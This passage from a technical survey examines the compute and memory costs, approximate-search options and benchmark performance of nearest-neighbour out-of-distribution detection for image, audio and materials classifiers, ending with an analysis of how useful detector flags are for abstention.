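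Two later measurements differ by nearly a factor of two. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 15.59 ms for a Faiss search of the ImageNet bank on an RTX 3090, not far above the 11 ms needed to read the bank from memory. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports 8.26 ms per image for kNN, also on an RTX 3090. Both papers list about 20 GiB of storage, twice what the ImageNet embeddings need at four bytes per number. Eight-byte numbers or a second copy of the bank would explain the difference.

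*TriScore* (2026) reports the least favorable result for kNN, from timing 16 detectors on a CIFAR-10 benchmark with an H100 data-center GPU. The full run took 25.6 seconds with maximum softmax probability, 46.1 with ViM and 380.4 with kNN. According to the paper, the gap should widen on ImageNet, where the bank is 26 times as large.

The search involves too little arithmetic to explain a fifteenfold slowdown on CIFAR-10. Searching 50,000 embeddings of 512 numbers takes about 26 million multiplications, while a ResNet-18 needs about half a billion to process one small image. Sun and colleagues' search of a far larger bank added only 46% to the running time. The CIFAR-10 code may have run the search on the CPU instead of the GPU. *TriScore* describes the figures as timings of particular implementations. Another score in its comparison took 84.8 seconds even though it needs only the class probabilities.

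In *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, the method took 1.04 to 1.26 times as long with kNN as with the energy score on four datasets. The ratio was highest on MNIST, where the classifier is small and fast, so added work makes up a larger share of the running time. Storage on MNIST grew much more than running time, from 18.7 MB for the model alone to 229.7 MB with its memory bank, even though the bank used two-byte numbers. On a subset of ImageNet, the version that searches only the predicted class added less than 5% to the running time.

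### Is the Mahalanobis score slow?

Sun and colleagues report a time of 35.83 ms for the Mahalanobis score, about five times that of the softmax baseline. The score needs only about 6 million multiplications once the embedding is available, so evaluating the formula can't account for the extra time.

Code that evaluates (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) separately for each of 1,000 classes multiplies by a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix 1,000 times. That takes about 4.2 billion multiplications, more than the exact neighbor search and about as many as the forward pass.

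The original method of Lee and colleagues also alters each image slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, then scores the altered image. Many later versions omit this step. Finding the alteration requires a backward pass through the network, and scoring the altered image requires another forward pass. The published timing isn't detailed enough to show how much of the time this step takes.

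*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* left out the alteration because of the extra computation. Its Mahalanobis score took 1.03 to 1.40 times as long as the energy score, even though it combined distances from several layers. The networks were smaller than a ResNet-50, but the result suggests that a fivefold slowdown is probably not inherent in the method. The 2022 timings are therefore poor evidence that kNN is faster than a Gaussian model.

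### Storing fewer examples

#### Random subsampling

The simplest way to reduce memory and computation is to keep a random fraction of the bank and lower k in proportion. With 1% of ImageNet, the bank shrinks to about 105 MB and a search takes 26 million multiplications, less than 1% of the forward pass. The change in FPR95 was negligible on the cross-entropy network. On the SupCon network, FPR95 rose from 38.47% to 39.18%, with the largest increase on Textures, from 15.55% to 16.97%.

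Average results could hide damage to rare classes when only a random sample of the training data is stored. A 1% sample of ImageNet has about 13 examples per class, but a class with only 20 examples would have an 82% chance of being left out entirely. Sampling a minimum number from each class avoids this but requires labels.

#### Coresets

A coreset is a subset chosen to cover the data. The usual greedy method starts with one embedding and repeatedly adds the one farthest from all those already chosen. If it starts with the vector at 0 degrees and keeps three of the five vectors in the earlier example, it adds the one at 90 degrees and then the one at 20 degrees. A random choice of three would have a 40% chance of omitting the isolated vector at 90 degrees.

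The method covers the data reliably, but it also keeps isolated examples that don't belong there and thins out crowded regions. In the example, it keeps only one of the vectors at 0, 5 and 10 degrees, so r_2 for the query at 8 degrees rises from 0.05 to 0.21, above the old threshold of 0.2. The distances still measure how far an input is from the familiar data, but they no longer reflect how crowded its surroundings were. The threshold has to be set again, and a small k makes more sense.

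Adding a member to a coreset requires comparing it with the whole dataset, which takes as much computation as one exact search. Choosing 12,800 ImageNet embeddings would take a few minutes at 15.59 ms per search. Choosing a million from a larger collection could take many hours.

#### Learned exemplars

Mannix and Bondell go further and train the network around a few stored images, called exemplars.

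1. Embed and normalize the training images with a pretrained encoder.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, using as many clusters as the desired number of exemplars.
3. Keep the image closest to the center of each cluster.
4. Leave the encoder unchanged and train a small network on top of it, so that each training image lies close to the exemplars of its own class. The exemplars' embeddings change as this network learns.

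The classifier then predicts a class from an input's similarity to the exemplars. Because it has already computed those similarities, finding the distance to the nearest exemplar takes almost no extra computation. The table compares searching all training images with searching only the exemplars. The AUROCs are for the same trained network, with k = 1.

| Familiar data | Images searched | Search time | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
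|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.15 ms | 95.4% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.0002 ms | 94.4% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.15 ms | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 0.001 ms | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 258,951 | 0.75 ms | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-200 | 600 | 0.002 ms | 91.4% | 96.7% |

The loss is at most 1.1 points, and near-OOD detection improves slightly in two cases. Training appears to help, since with the pretrained encoder's own embeddings, cutting CIFAR-10 to 40 images lowered far-OOD AUROC from 98.1% to 94.7%.

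With so few images, performance depends on which ones are chosen. On CIFAR-10, exemplars picked at random from each class gave a near-OOD AUROC of 89.6%, compared with 94.4% for those picked by k-means. Mannix and Bondell warn that k-means can miss small classes entirely, and suggest clustering each class separately if labels are available.

#### Which examples are worth keeping?

K-means favors typical images, while the greedy coreset favors extreme ones. A test in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports keeping unusual images, though for a different detector. That detector computes each input's similarity to 2,048 stored training embeddings, then measures how poorly the main patterns of similarity in the training data reproduce those values. A large error suggests an unfamiliar input.

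On an ImageNet ResNet-50, average FPR95 was 49.94% with stored examples chosen at random, 58.23% with those the classifier was most confident about, and 38.15% with those it was least confident about. According to the paper, this is because random sampling leaves gaps in sparse regions. Familiar inputs in those gaps get high scores, which push up the threshold and let more unfamiliar inputs through.

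The detector with the low-confidence examples took 0.212 ms and used 83 MiB of memory, while kNN took 15.59 ms and used 20 GiB, with an FPR95 of 53.97%. The detector loses most of its accuracy advantage when the examples are chosen at random, so it would be useful to test the selection rule on ordinary kNN, although low-confidence images might give unfamiliar inputs close neighbors there, making them harder to flag.

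### Searching approximately

Another way to reduce search time is to keep every stored example but compare the input with only some of them. Faiss and similar libraries offer several methods for this. The examples below use the ImageNet bank and typical settings.

#### Inverted-file indexes

An inverted-file index divides the bank into cells with k-means and lists the embeddings in each. The search compares a query with the cell centers first, then with only the embeddings in the closest few cells. With 1,024 cells and eight searched per query, this takes about 11,000 comparisons instead of 1.28 million.

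The search misses any neighbor outside the eight cells it checks. A large k makes misses more likely, because the 1,000 nearest embeddings can be spread over many cells and those eight contain only about 10,000 candidates. Searching more cells reduces the misses but takes longer. The index doesn't save memory, since it still stores every embedding.

#### Product quantization

Product quantization compresses the embeddings. It might split each vector of 2,048 numbers into 64 blocks of 32. K-means finds 256 typical patterns for each block position, and the index replaces each block with the one-byte number of its closest pattern. An embedding then takes 64 bytes instead of 8,192, and the whole bank takes 82 MB plus about 2 MB for the patterns.

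To search, the computer calculates the squared distance from each block of the query to each of the 256 patterns and stores the results in a table. It can then estimate the squared distance to any stored embedding by adding 64 values from the table.

Compression makes the distances inexact, and even an error of a few percent could hide the small difference between the scores of a familiar truck and an unfamiliar pickup. Storing each number in two bytes is a much milder compression that halves the ImageNet bank to 5.2 GB and rounds each number by at most about 0.05%.

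#### Graph search

A graph index links each stored embedding to a few dozen others nearby. The search starts at one embedding, moves to whichever linked embedding is closest to the query, and repeats this until no link leads closer. Hierarchical navigable small world (HNSW) graphs add upper layers with few points and long links, so the search can get near the query in a few steps before it moves down to the layer that contains every embedding. The number of comparisons grows much more slowly than the number of stored embeddings.

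The search can stop in the wrong place and miss closer neighbors. Keeping a longer list of candidates reduces this risk but slows the search. The list must have at least k entries, so k = 1,000 removes some of the speed advantage. The links also take extra memory, but only a few hundred bytes per embedding.

*Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) used an HNSW index with embeddings from the vision transformer DINOv2 on a laptop processor. Embedding an image took about 0.05 seconds and accounted for most of the total time, so a faster search would save little time when a large encoder runs on slow hardware.

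#### What missed neighbors do to the score

Inverted-file and graph searches can miss close neighbors. If they compute exact distances to the candidates they find, these misses can only increase r_k, making inputs look less familiar. A threshold set using exact search would therefore flag too many familiar inputs. Setting the threshold with the same approximate index used for scoring restores the intended 5%. Misses then hurt detection only to the extent that they make familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. Product quantization can overestimate or underestimate distances, but the threshold should still be set with the index used for scoring.

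Small banks of embeddings may not need techniques for saving memory or speeding up search. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* found no speedup from Faiss on MNIST and compared each input with every stored embedding.

### Billions of images in milliseconds?

Sun and colleagues write that modern approximate search takes milliseconds "even when the database contains billions of images". They cite Johnson, Douze and Jégou's work on billion-scale search, but they use exact search in their own experiments, on at most 1.28 million embeddings.

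For the embeddings in their ImageNet test, the claim can't hold without compression. A billion vectors of 2,048 four-byte numbers take about 8.2 TB, which would fill more than 100 graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each. An exact search would need 2 trillion multiplications per image, about as many as 500 forward passes of a ResNet-50 take.

At 64 bytes per embedding, product quantization reduces the bank to 64 GB, which fits on one such card. A card that reads 2 TB per second would still need 32 ms to read the whole bank. Adding an inverted-file index that examines 1% of the bank would bring this below a millisecond. The claim is therefore plausible for compressed, approximate search, but the detection results do not measure accuracy under those conditions. Building the bank would take one card 81 days, at 7.04 ms per image for a billion images.

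A detector probably doesn't need a bank that large. If 12,800 embeddings work about as well as 1.28 million on ImageNet, a small random sample from a billion images may also be enough, unless the data include many rare kinds of input.

### One embedding per location

Image segmentation labels every part of an image, so a detector for it has to score every location. *Far Away in the Deep Space* reports search times for road scenes of 1,280 by 720 pixels. With one embedding per 16-by-16-pixel square, an image of that size produces 3,600 queries. Comparing all of them with 100,000 stored embeddings of 384 numbers each takes about 138 billion multiplications, the equivalent of 53 exact searches of the ImageNet bank.

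Storing an embedding for every location in the training images would take far more memory. Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, has 2,975 training images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. At the same spacing, they produce 24 million embeddings, which take about 37 GB.

The paper compared random subsampling with greedy coresets, built either from all the data or separately for each class, such as road or vegetation. The ranking depended on the network and the number of stored embeddings. With enough embeddings, all three methods did about equally well, with the per-class coreset slightly ahead. It was also faster to build than a coreset of all the data. Earlier work on factory inspection had found coresets much better than random samples, but images of one product vary less than street scenes.

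On road scenes, accuracy was still improving at a million stored embeddings, the largest number tested. It therefore didn't level off as early as on ImageNet, where 1% of the bank was enough. Only random sampling was tested at a million embeddings, because building coresets that large would have taken too long.

A search that took more computation did not produce a larger improvement. Of four encoders, the ResNet-50 required the most computation to search because its embeddings were long and closely spaced. Adding neighbor distances to its energy score raised average precision, which summarizes detection over all thresholds, from 28.6% to 33.6% on one set of road scenes. For a small vision transformer, which took less computation to search, average precision rose from 56.4% to 79.8%. Spacing the embeddings more widely also reduces computation, but the paper found that coarse grids do worse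 on small obstacles.

### Searching every layer

Papernot and McDaniel's layer-wise method multiplies storage and search because it keeps the output of every layer for every training input. The early layers are the largest, and some in their networks have tens of thousands of values. A layer with 20,000 values takes 4.8 GB to store for the 60,000 MNIST training images. The first layer of a ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 values per ImageNet image, or 4.1 TB for the training set.

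Papernot and McDaniel sped up the search with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar vectors in the same bucket and compares a query only with the vectors in its bucket. A simple version uses random planes and groups vectors that fall on the same side of every plane. With 16 planes, two vectors 10 degrees apart have about a 40% chance of sharing a bucket, while two vectors 60 degrees apart have a 0.15% chance. Using ten sets of planes raises the closer pair's chance of sharing at least one bucket to more than 99%, but requires ten tables. Papernot and McDaniel used a more advanced version that adapts the buckets to the data. Hashing shortens the search, but the full layer outputs must still be stored.

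### Changing the memory bank

A memory bank is easy to change. Adding an ImageNet example takes one forward pass and 8 KB of storage, and removing one means deleting its embedding. *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) makes the same argument for classifiers that predict from stored examples, because retraining an ordinary classifier whenever the classes change takes a lot of computation. With the paper's original code, processing ImageNet's 50,000 validation images took about four minutes with a neighbor search and just under two with a linear classifier. The paper describes storage costs as almost negligible, but its price estimate is for a solid-state drive, and a fast search needs the bank in working memory.

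Updating a kNN detector's bank solves only part of the problem. If someone adds photographs of pickups, the detector will start to accept pickups, but the classifier still has no "pickup" class and will mislabel them. Accepting new kinds of images is therefore worse than flagging them, unless they belong to an existing class. The encoder was also trained without the new images, so it may embed them poorly. Retraining it would make all stored embeddings obsolete, and recomputing ImageNet's would take about two and a half hours at 7.04 ms per image.

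Adding stored examples shrinks neighbor distances, so the threshold needs checking after a large update. Approximate indexes complicate updates because their cells and compression patterns are based on the original data and may fit new data poorly.

Some methods update their memory while in use. *OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of inputs that appear unfamiliar and uses it to score later inputs. Its scoring step takes about a third as long as kNN's. But a familiar input stored in the dictionary by mistake can make similar familiar inputs look unfamiliar.

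### Keeping data derived from the training set

Whoever runs the detector also has to hold the bank, which contains data derived from individual training examples. This may be unacceptable if the examples are medical scans, or impossible if the supplier of a network releases only its weights. With k = 1, an exact copy of a stored image gets a distance of zero, so anyone who can see the scores can test whether a particular image is in the bank. A larger k makes this harder. Deleting an example from the bank doesn't remove its influence on the encoder's weights, so deletion may not satisfy a request to erase someone's data.

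Class means and a shared covariance reveal less about individual training images, since each ImageNet image contributes less than 0.2% of its class mean. Exemplars expose only a few images, which could come from people who have consented. *TriScore* uses no training data and relies on a small set of statistics from familiar validation images, but it runs the network on three versions of each input and needs three partial backward passes. Its AUROC was lower than kNN's on four of five unfamiliar datasets with an ImageNet vision transformer and on two of five with a ResNet-50.

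## Which unfamiliar inputs are caught and which are missed

A kNN detector can catch nearly all unfamiliar inputs of one kind and miss most of another, even with the same network and threshold. The table compares the FPR95 of kNN and maximum softmax probability in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, using the same ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy.

| Unfamiliar data | kNN | Maximum softmax probability |
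|---|---|---|
| Textures | 10.90% | 68.00% |
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 59.77% | 54.99% |
| SUN (scenes) | 68.88% | 70.83% |
| Places (scenes) | 78.15% | 73.99% |

The Textures dataset accounts for all of kNN's advantage over softmax probability. The reported average for kNN is about 12 points better over all four datasets, but over the other three it is 68.9%, slightly worse than the 66.6% for softmax probability.

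Sun and colleagues did not test why the datasets differ so much. One plausible explanation is that a close-up of bark or woven cloth shows no object, so it activates the network's features in a combination that few training images produce. Scenes have more in common with the training data, because ImageNet photographs often show objects in rooms, streets and landscapes, and some classes, such as "lakeside", are themselves scenes. A photograph of a hotel lobby could therefore have an embedding close to those of many training images, although it belongs to no training class.

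### The OpenOOD v1.5 results

OpenOOD v1.5 makes such comparisons easier to interpret by testing every detector on the same networks and the same near-OOD and far-OOD datasets. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and used a public ResNet-50 for the main ImageNet-1K results. They computed AUROC on each unfamiliar dataset and averaged it within the near and far groups.

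Each near group includes a dataset from the same source as the training data. For example, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from the larger Tiny Images collection. A detector tested on such a pair can make little use of differences in how people collected or processed the images.

| Training data | kNN, near | Softmax, near | kNN, far | Softmax, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64% | 88.03% | 92.96% | 90.73% |
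| CIFAR-100 | about 80% | 80.27% | 82.40% | 77.76% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.57% | 83.34% | 93.16% | 90.13% |
| ImageNet-1K | 71.10% | 76.02% | 90.18% | 85.23% |

kNN did better than softmax probability on far-OOD data in all four cases. On near-OOD data it was ahead for CIFAR-10, about level for CIFAR-100, and behind for both versions of ImageNet. An AUROC of 71.10% means that in 29% of pairs, the near-OOD image looked more familiar than the ImageNet test image.

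The two ImageNet benchmarks use the same unfamiliar datasets, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how the number of classes affects detection. Going from 200 to 1,000 classes lowered kNN's AUROC by 10.5 points on near-OOD data but only 3.0 on far-OOD data. Softmax probability's AUROC fell by 7.3 and 4.9 points, respectively. With more classes, training examples may fill more of the embedding space, making a similar but unfamiliar object more likely to land near one. The network also changed from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

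### Newer networks

Lee and Kang tested kNN on 11 public ImageNet networks in *Dataset identity, not novelty* (October 2026). On the ResNet-50 from OpenOOD v1.5, their AUROCs were nearly the same as the 2023 OpenOOD v1.5 results, at 71.48% for near-OOD data and 89.71% for far-OOD data. Averaged over all 11 networks, kNN did slightly worse than softmax probability on near-OOD data (76.05% vs. 77.17%) and better on far-OOD data (89.66% vs. 85.24%).

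On near-OOD inputs, kNN beat softmax probability on six of the 11 networks. Its average was lower than softmax probability's mainly because it was 12 points behind on MobileNetV3-L, a small network designed for phones. Without that network, both scores average 77.4%.

kNN also did better than softmax probability on one near-OOD dataset and worse on the other. On NINCO, it was ahead on nine of the 11 networks and averaged 82.5%, compared with 81.0% for softmax probability. On SSB-hard, it was ahead on only three and averaged 69.6%, compared with 73.4%. These figures somewhat overstate kNN's performance, because Lee and Kang chose the best k for each network using the test data.

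The table shows kNN's AUROC on six of the networks.

| Network | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-L | 57.2% | 68.2% | 62.9% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 58.9% | 73.4% | 76.9% | 95.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 63.0% | 80.0% | 86.1% | 96.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 66.7% | 82.7% | 91.5% | 89.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 74.5% | 88.2% | 98.3% | 90.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 84.0% | 92.3% | 98.7% | 91.5% |

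Whether textures are easier to detect than plants and animals depends on the encoder as well as the images. On the ResNet-50, FPR95 was 15.67% for Textures and 64.29% for iNaturalist, much as in the 2022 study, but on SwinV2-B it was 38.51% for Textures and 7.46% for iNaturalist.

FPR95 was lower on iNaturalist than on Textures for four of the 11 networks, all of which were first trained on a much larger image collection. For three of them, including SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-B, that collection was the full ImageNet, which has thousands of categories beyond the usual 1,000. Many of these categories are plants and animals, and SSB-hard is drawn from the full ImageNet too. Some "unfamiliar" images may therefore show things that the encoder has learned to recognize, even though the final classifier has no class for them. That could improve a detector's results on these benchmarks without helping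 it flag objects that are also new to the encoder.

The same caution applies to DINOv2, the vision transformer pretrained without labels. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran kNN on its embeddings without further training on ImageNet. FPR95 averaged 29.27% on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and 8.9% on NINCO and ImageNet-O, two sets they chose as especially challenging. Müller and Hein's 44 networks had an average FPR95 of 61.5% on NINCO.

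Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to DINOv2's training, which preserves image details that training a model to match images to captions can lose. When they trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet's classes, detection got worse on three of the first four datasets. This fits the idea that learning to classify can remove details that would identify an unfamiliar object. But DINOv2 also learned from a very large collection of images, which probably included many of the objects in these tests.

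Nearest-neighbor distance scores can miss even plainly different images. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million images, sorts unfamiliar inputs into near, far, extreme and synthetic groups. For a network without ImageNet pretraining, kNN had AUROCs of 83.8% on the near group, 88.3% on far, 91.8% on extreme and 89.1% on synthetic. GRAM, a method that looks for unusual correlations between activations in many layers, reached 91.4%, 94.8%, 99.99% and 99.95% on the same groups. The network's activations therefore differed for the extreme and synthetic images, but the distances between its embeddings captured only part of the difference.

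### New classes close to known ones

A new class is hard to detect when the encoder represents it much like a known one, as with the pickup and other trucks. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (2026) illustrates this with two-dimensional plots of embeddings, where near-OOD images are harder to separate from familiar ones than far-OOD images.

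Benchmarks can make new classes look easier to detect than they are. If the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections, a detector may respond to differences in framing, resolution or processing instead of to the new class. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a SupCon network, kNN accepted as familiar 1.78% of images from one version of the LSUN scene collection but 21.52% from another, LSUN-FIX. Both versions show scenes, so how the images were prepared may matter more here than what they depict. Zhang and colleagues excluded two other versions of common datasets because obvious artifacts made detection trivial.

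To remove most of these differences, *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) took both familiar and unfamiliar images from the full ImageNet collection. The researchers excluded categories that contain or belong to one of the 1,000 training classes, then checked the rest by hand for classes that people could not tell apart, such as "viola" and "violin". The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes. They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks, and the table shows the average AUROC for two of the scores. The last three rows use changed images of the training classes as the familiar set.

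| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | kNN | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | OpenImage-O | 76.0% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-OOD | 59.3% | 79.8% |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C) | ImageNet-OOD | 39.7% | 55.5% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | ImageNet-OOD | 36.9% | 48.0% |
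| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | ImageNet-OOD | 26.3% | 46.4% |

kNN did almost 17 points worse on ImageNet-OOD than on OpenImage-O, which comes from another collection, while softmax probability did only 5 points worse. This suggests that much of kNN's success on OpenImage-O came from differences between the collections. The classes differ too, which could explain some of the drop.

These results are probably worse than kNN's usual performance. Its AUROC of 76.0% on OpenImage-O is about 10 points lower than Lee and Kang measured on each of two ResNet-50 networks, so the networks or settings used for these results may have suited kNN poorly. But the result on ImageNet-OOD is close to the 63.0% that Lee and Kang found for SSB-hard on a ResNet-50. Like ImageNet-OOD, SSB-hard comes from the full ImageNet, whereas NINCO, on which kNN did much better, includes images from other sources.

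Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used embeddings from CLIP, a separate encoder, to sort unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by how much they differed from the training data. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were strongest in the near group. Scores that use the geometry of the embeddings, including NNGuide, became more competitive as the difference grew.

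### Known classes in an unusual style

A blurry photograph of a dog counts as familiar in these benchmarks, but blur changes its embedding. If the training set contains few blurry photographs, the image may lie far from every stored dog embedding, in which case the detector flags it. The distance alone doesn't show whether the subject or the style is unusual.

Zhang and colleagues test this with what they call full-spectrum detection, which adds changed images of known classes to the familiar test set and keeps the unfamiliar datasets the same. For ImageNet, the added images are 10,000 corrupted photographs sampled from ImageNet-C, the renditions in ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set for the same classes. A good detector should accept all of these and still flag new classes.

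Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near-OOD data in this test. The AUROC of softmax probability fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD data and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD data. MOS, which groups the classes into broader categories during training, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

kNN can do badly on this problem, as Yang and colleagues found in a harsher version of the test, where the familiar set contains only changed images and no ordinary photographs. With sketches, kNN's AUROC was 26.3%, which means that when a sketch of a known class was paired with a photograph of a new class, kNN scored the sketch as less familiar about three times out of four. Someone using kNN to collect photographs of new classes would get many sketches of known ones.

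Whether flagging a blurry dog is a mistake depends on what the flag is for. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown, and that flagging such images wastes the classifier's ability to handle them. But classifiers often misclassify these images. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.18% on ordinary ImageNet test images and 54.35% once the changed images were included, so it was below 54.35% on the changed images alone. If the flag means "check this prediction", many of those flags were useful.

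### Familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong

Some researchers count an input as unfamiliar if the classifier gets it wrong, whether it shows a new class or a known one. Under this definition, in tests by Yang and colleagues on ordinary ImageNet images combined with ImageNet-OOD, kNN had an average AUROC of 55.0%, compared with 86.9% for softmax probability. When sketches replaced the ordinary images, kNN fell below chance to 47.2%, while softmax probability reached 76.8%.

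None of the other eight scores beat softmax probability at this task. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple scores based on class probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

A misclassified image's nearest neighbors often belong to the class it was mistaken for. Its r_k can then be small enough that the kNN detector accepts it.

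#### A test on radar images

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) examined both kinds of error with radar images of ten classes of object. They trained small residual networks on simulated images with heavy random noise added, then ran the kNN detector with k = 1 and set the threshold to flag about 1% of noisy simulated images. The table shows the results for one of four networks they studied closely.

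| Test images | Flagged | Accuracy on flagged images | Accuracy on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy simulated images | 1.6% | 82.7% | 95.9% |
| Simulated images without noise | 66.2% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| Real radar images, similar viewing angle | 30.2% | 52.2% | 76.3% |
| Real radar images, much higher viewing angle | 87.7% | 25.0% | 35.7% |

The detector flagged two-thirds of the noise-free simulated images, although the network classified almost all of them correctly. These images are clearer than the training images but still unlike them. On real images from a similar angle, flagged images were misclassified more often than accepted ones, so the distance was somewhat useful for predicting errors. Still, of these 1,345 images, the detector accepted about 220 that were misclassified and flagged about 210 that were classified correctly.

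With all four networks, the detector flagged every image in two sets unrelated to the task, grayscale photographs of household objects and random noise. But Rainey and colleagues conclude that it is not a good proxy for whether a network can perform its task on new data. Across 50 networks, the share of images accepted had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of the four radar datasets, the real images from a similar angle, and that correlation was modest, at 0.36.

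### Audio

*On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Bukhsh and Saeed, 2022) applied kNN to sound classifiers, including one that recognized 31 spoken English keywords. The table shows FPR95 for kNN, softmax probability and ODIN, which modifies softmax probability by adding a temperature and slightly altering the input.

| Unfamiliar audio | kNN | ODIN | Maximum softmax probability |
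|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional speech (CREMA-D) | 2.63% | 2.51% | 31.17% |
| Speech in several languages (Voxforge) | 2.73% | 2.40% | 31.24% |
| Coughs, sneezes and similar sounds (Vocalsound) | 4.65% | 2.87% | 36.23% |
| Spoken requests (FluentSpeech) | 7.62% | 7.30% | 42.82% |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 9.75% | 5.50% | 34.00% |
| Spanish keywords | 39.37% | 56.21% | 67.33% |
| Spoken commands (SpeechCommands) | 52.29% | 63.44% | 73.01% |

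The hard cases resemble those for images. kNN accepted 39% of the Spanish keywords and 52% of the spoken commands. Both sets, like the training data, are short recordings of single words. kNN accepted less than 10% of each of the other sets. Some of the spoken commands may also be among the 31 English keywords, in which case accepting them would be correct.

ODIN was slightly better than kNN on five of the seven sets, and kNN's overall advantage came entirely from the two hard ones. kNN did worse than softmax probability on similar inputs with ImageNet classifiers, but its results on the hard sets show that this weakness is not a general property of neighbor distances.

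The choice of encoder also affected kNN's results. For a classifier of coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds, kNN's average FPR95 was 43.94% with a MobileNet and 16.71% with an EfficientNet-B0. It beat ODIN by 20 points with the MobileNet and by less than 0.1 points with the EfficientNet-B0.

### Materials

In the November 2026 materials benchmark by Yu and colleagues, kNN was close to chance on average. With k = 20, its AUROC exceeded 55% in only about 10% of the 264 combinations of task, network and split. With three other methods of choosing the unfamiliar group, kNN still stayed within about 5 points of chance on the two tasks tested.

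Among the settings where the networks' average prediction error was larger on unfamiliar materials than on familiar ones, the AUROC of the distance-based detectors tended to rise with the size of the difference. This is encouraging, because a detector is most useful where predictions fail. But measuring the difference requires the true properties of the unfamiliar materials, so a user can't check in advance whether a new search is one of the favorable cases.

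### What a flag is worth for abstention

Suppose a classifier abstains whenever the kNN detector flags an input, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs. At that threshold, Sun and colleagues found that the detector missed an average of 29.15% of unfamiliar inputs (its FPR95) on a CIFAR-10 network trained with cross-entropy. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with that miss rate catches about 71 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so only about one in eight flagged inputs is unfamiliar.

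The number of false flags stays the same however well the detector separates the two groups, because the threshold fixes it.

| Case | FPR95 | Unfamiliar inputs caught | Familiar inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 0% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Textures, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 10.90% | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 average | 29.15% | 71 | 495 | 13% |
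| Places, ImageNet ResNet-50 | 78.15% | 22 | 495 | 4% |

Even if a detector caught every unfamiliar input, only one in six of its flags would be correct at this threshold. A stricter threshold would reduce false flags but miss more unfamiliar inputs. The share of correct flags rises quickly when unfamiliar inputs are more common. If they made up 10% of the stream, the CIFAR-10 detector would catch about 709 of them and flag 450 familiar inputs, so 61% of its flags would be correct.

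A low share of correct flags may still be acceptable. In the 1% example, abstaining prevents 71 wrong predictions but causes 495 needless reviews, or about seven for each error prevented. That is worthwhile if a review takes a radiologist a minute and an error could harm a patient, but not if the classifier is sorting holiday photographs.

The calculation leaves out the classifier's mistakes on familiar inputs. The CIFAR-10 network in this example was 94.21% accurate, so it misclassifies about 573 of the 9,900 familiar inputs. If the detector flagged those mistakes no more often than other familiar inputs, it would accept about 545 of them, compared with 29 unfamiliar inputs. Even if it flagged half of the mistakes, the rest would outnumber the missed unfamiliar inputs by about ten to one. For this stream, a user who wants fewer wrong predictions should also reject predictions with low softmax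 probability.

Yu and colleagues measured how much abstaining on unfamiliar materials reduces prediction error. They rejected the materials that each detector scored as most unfamiliar, then compared the remaining error with the error left after random rejection and after rejecting the worst predictions first. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and rejecting the worst predictions first scores 1, the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, so they did better than random rejection but left most of the avoidable error in place.

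The total number of flags can be more informative than any single flag. A stream of 10,000 familiar inputs should produce about 500 flags, with a standard deviation of about 22. The stream with 1% unfamiliar inputs produces about 566, an increase of three standard deviations. A user with a large enough familiar sample to set the threshold accurately could therefore notice that something has changed, even though most individual flags are wrong. The user could not tell from the count what had changed, since a new camera that slightly blurs every photograph could raise it just as much as a new kind of object.
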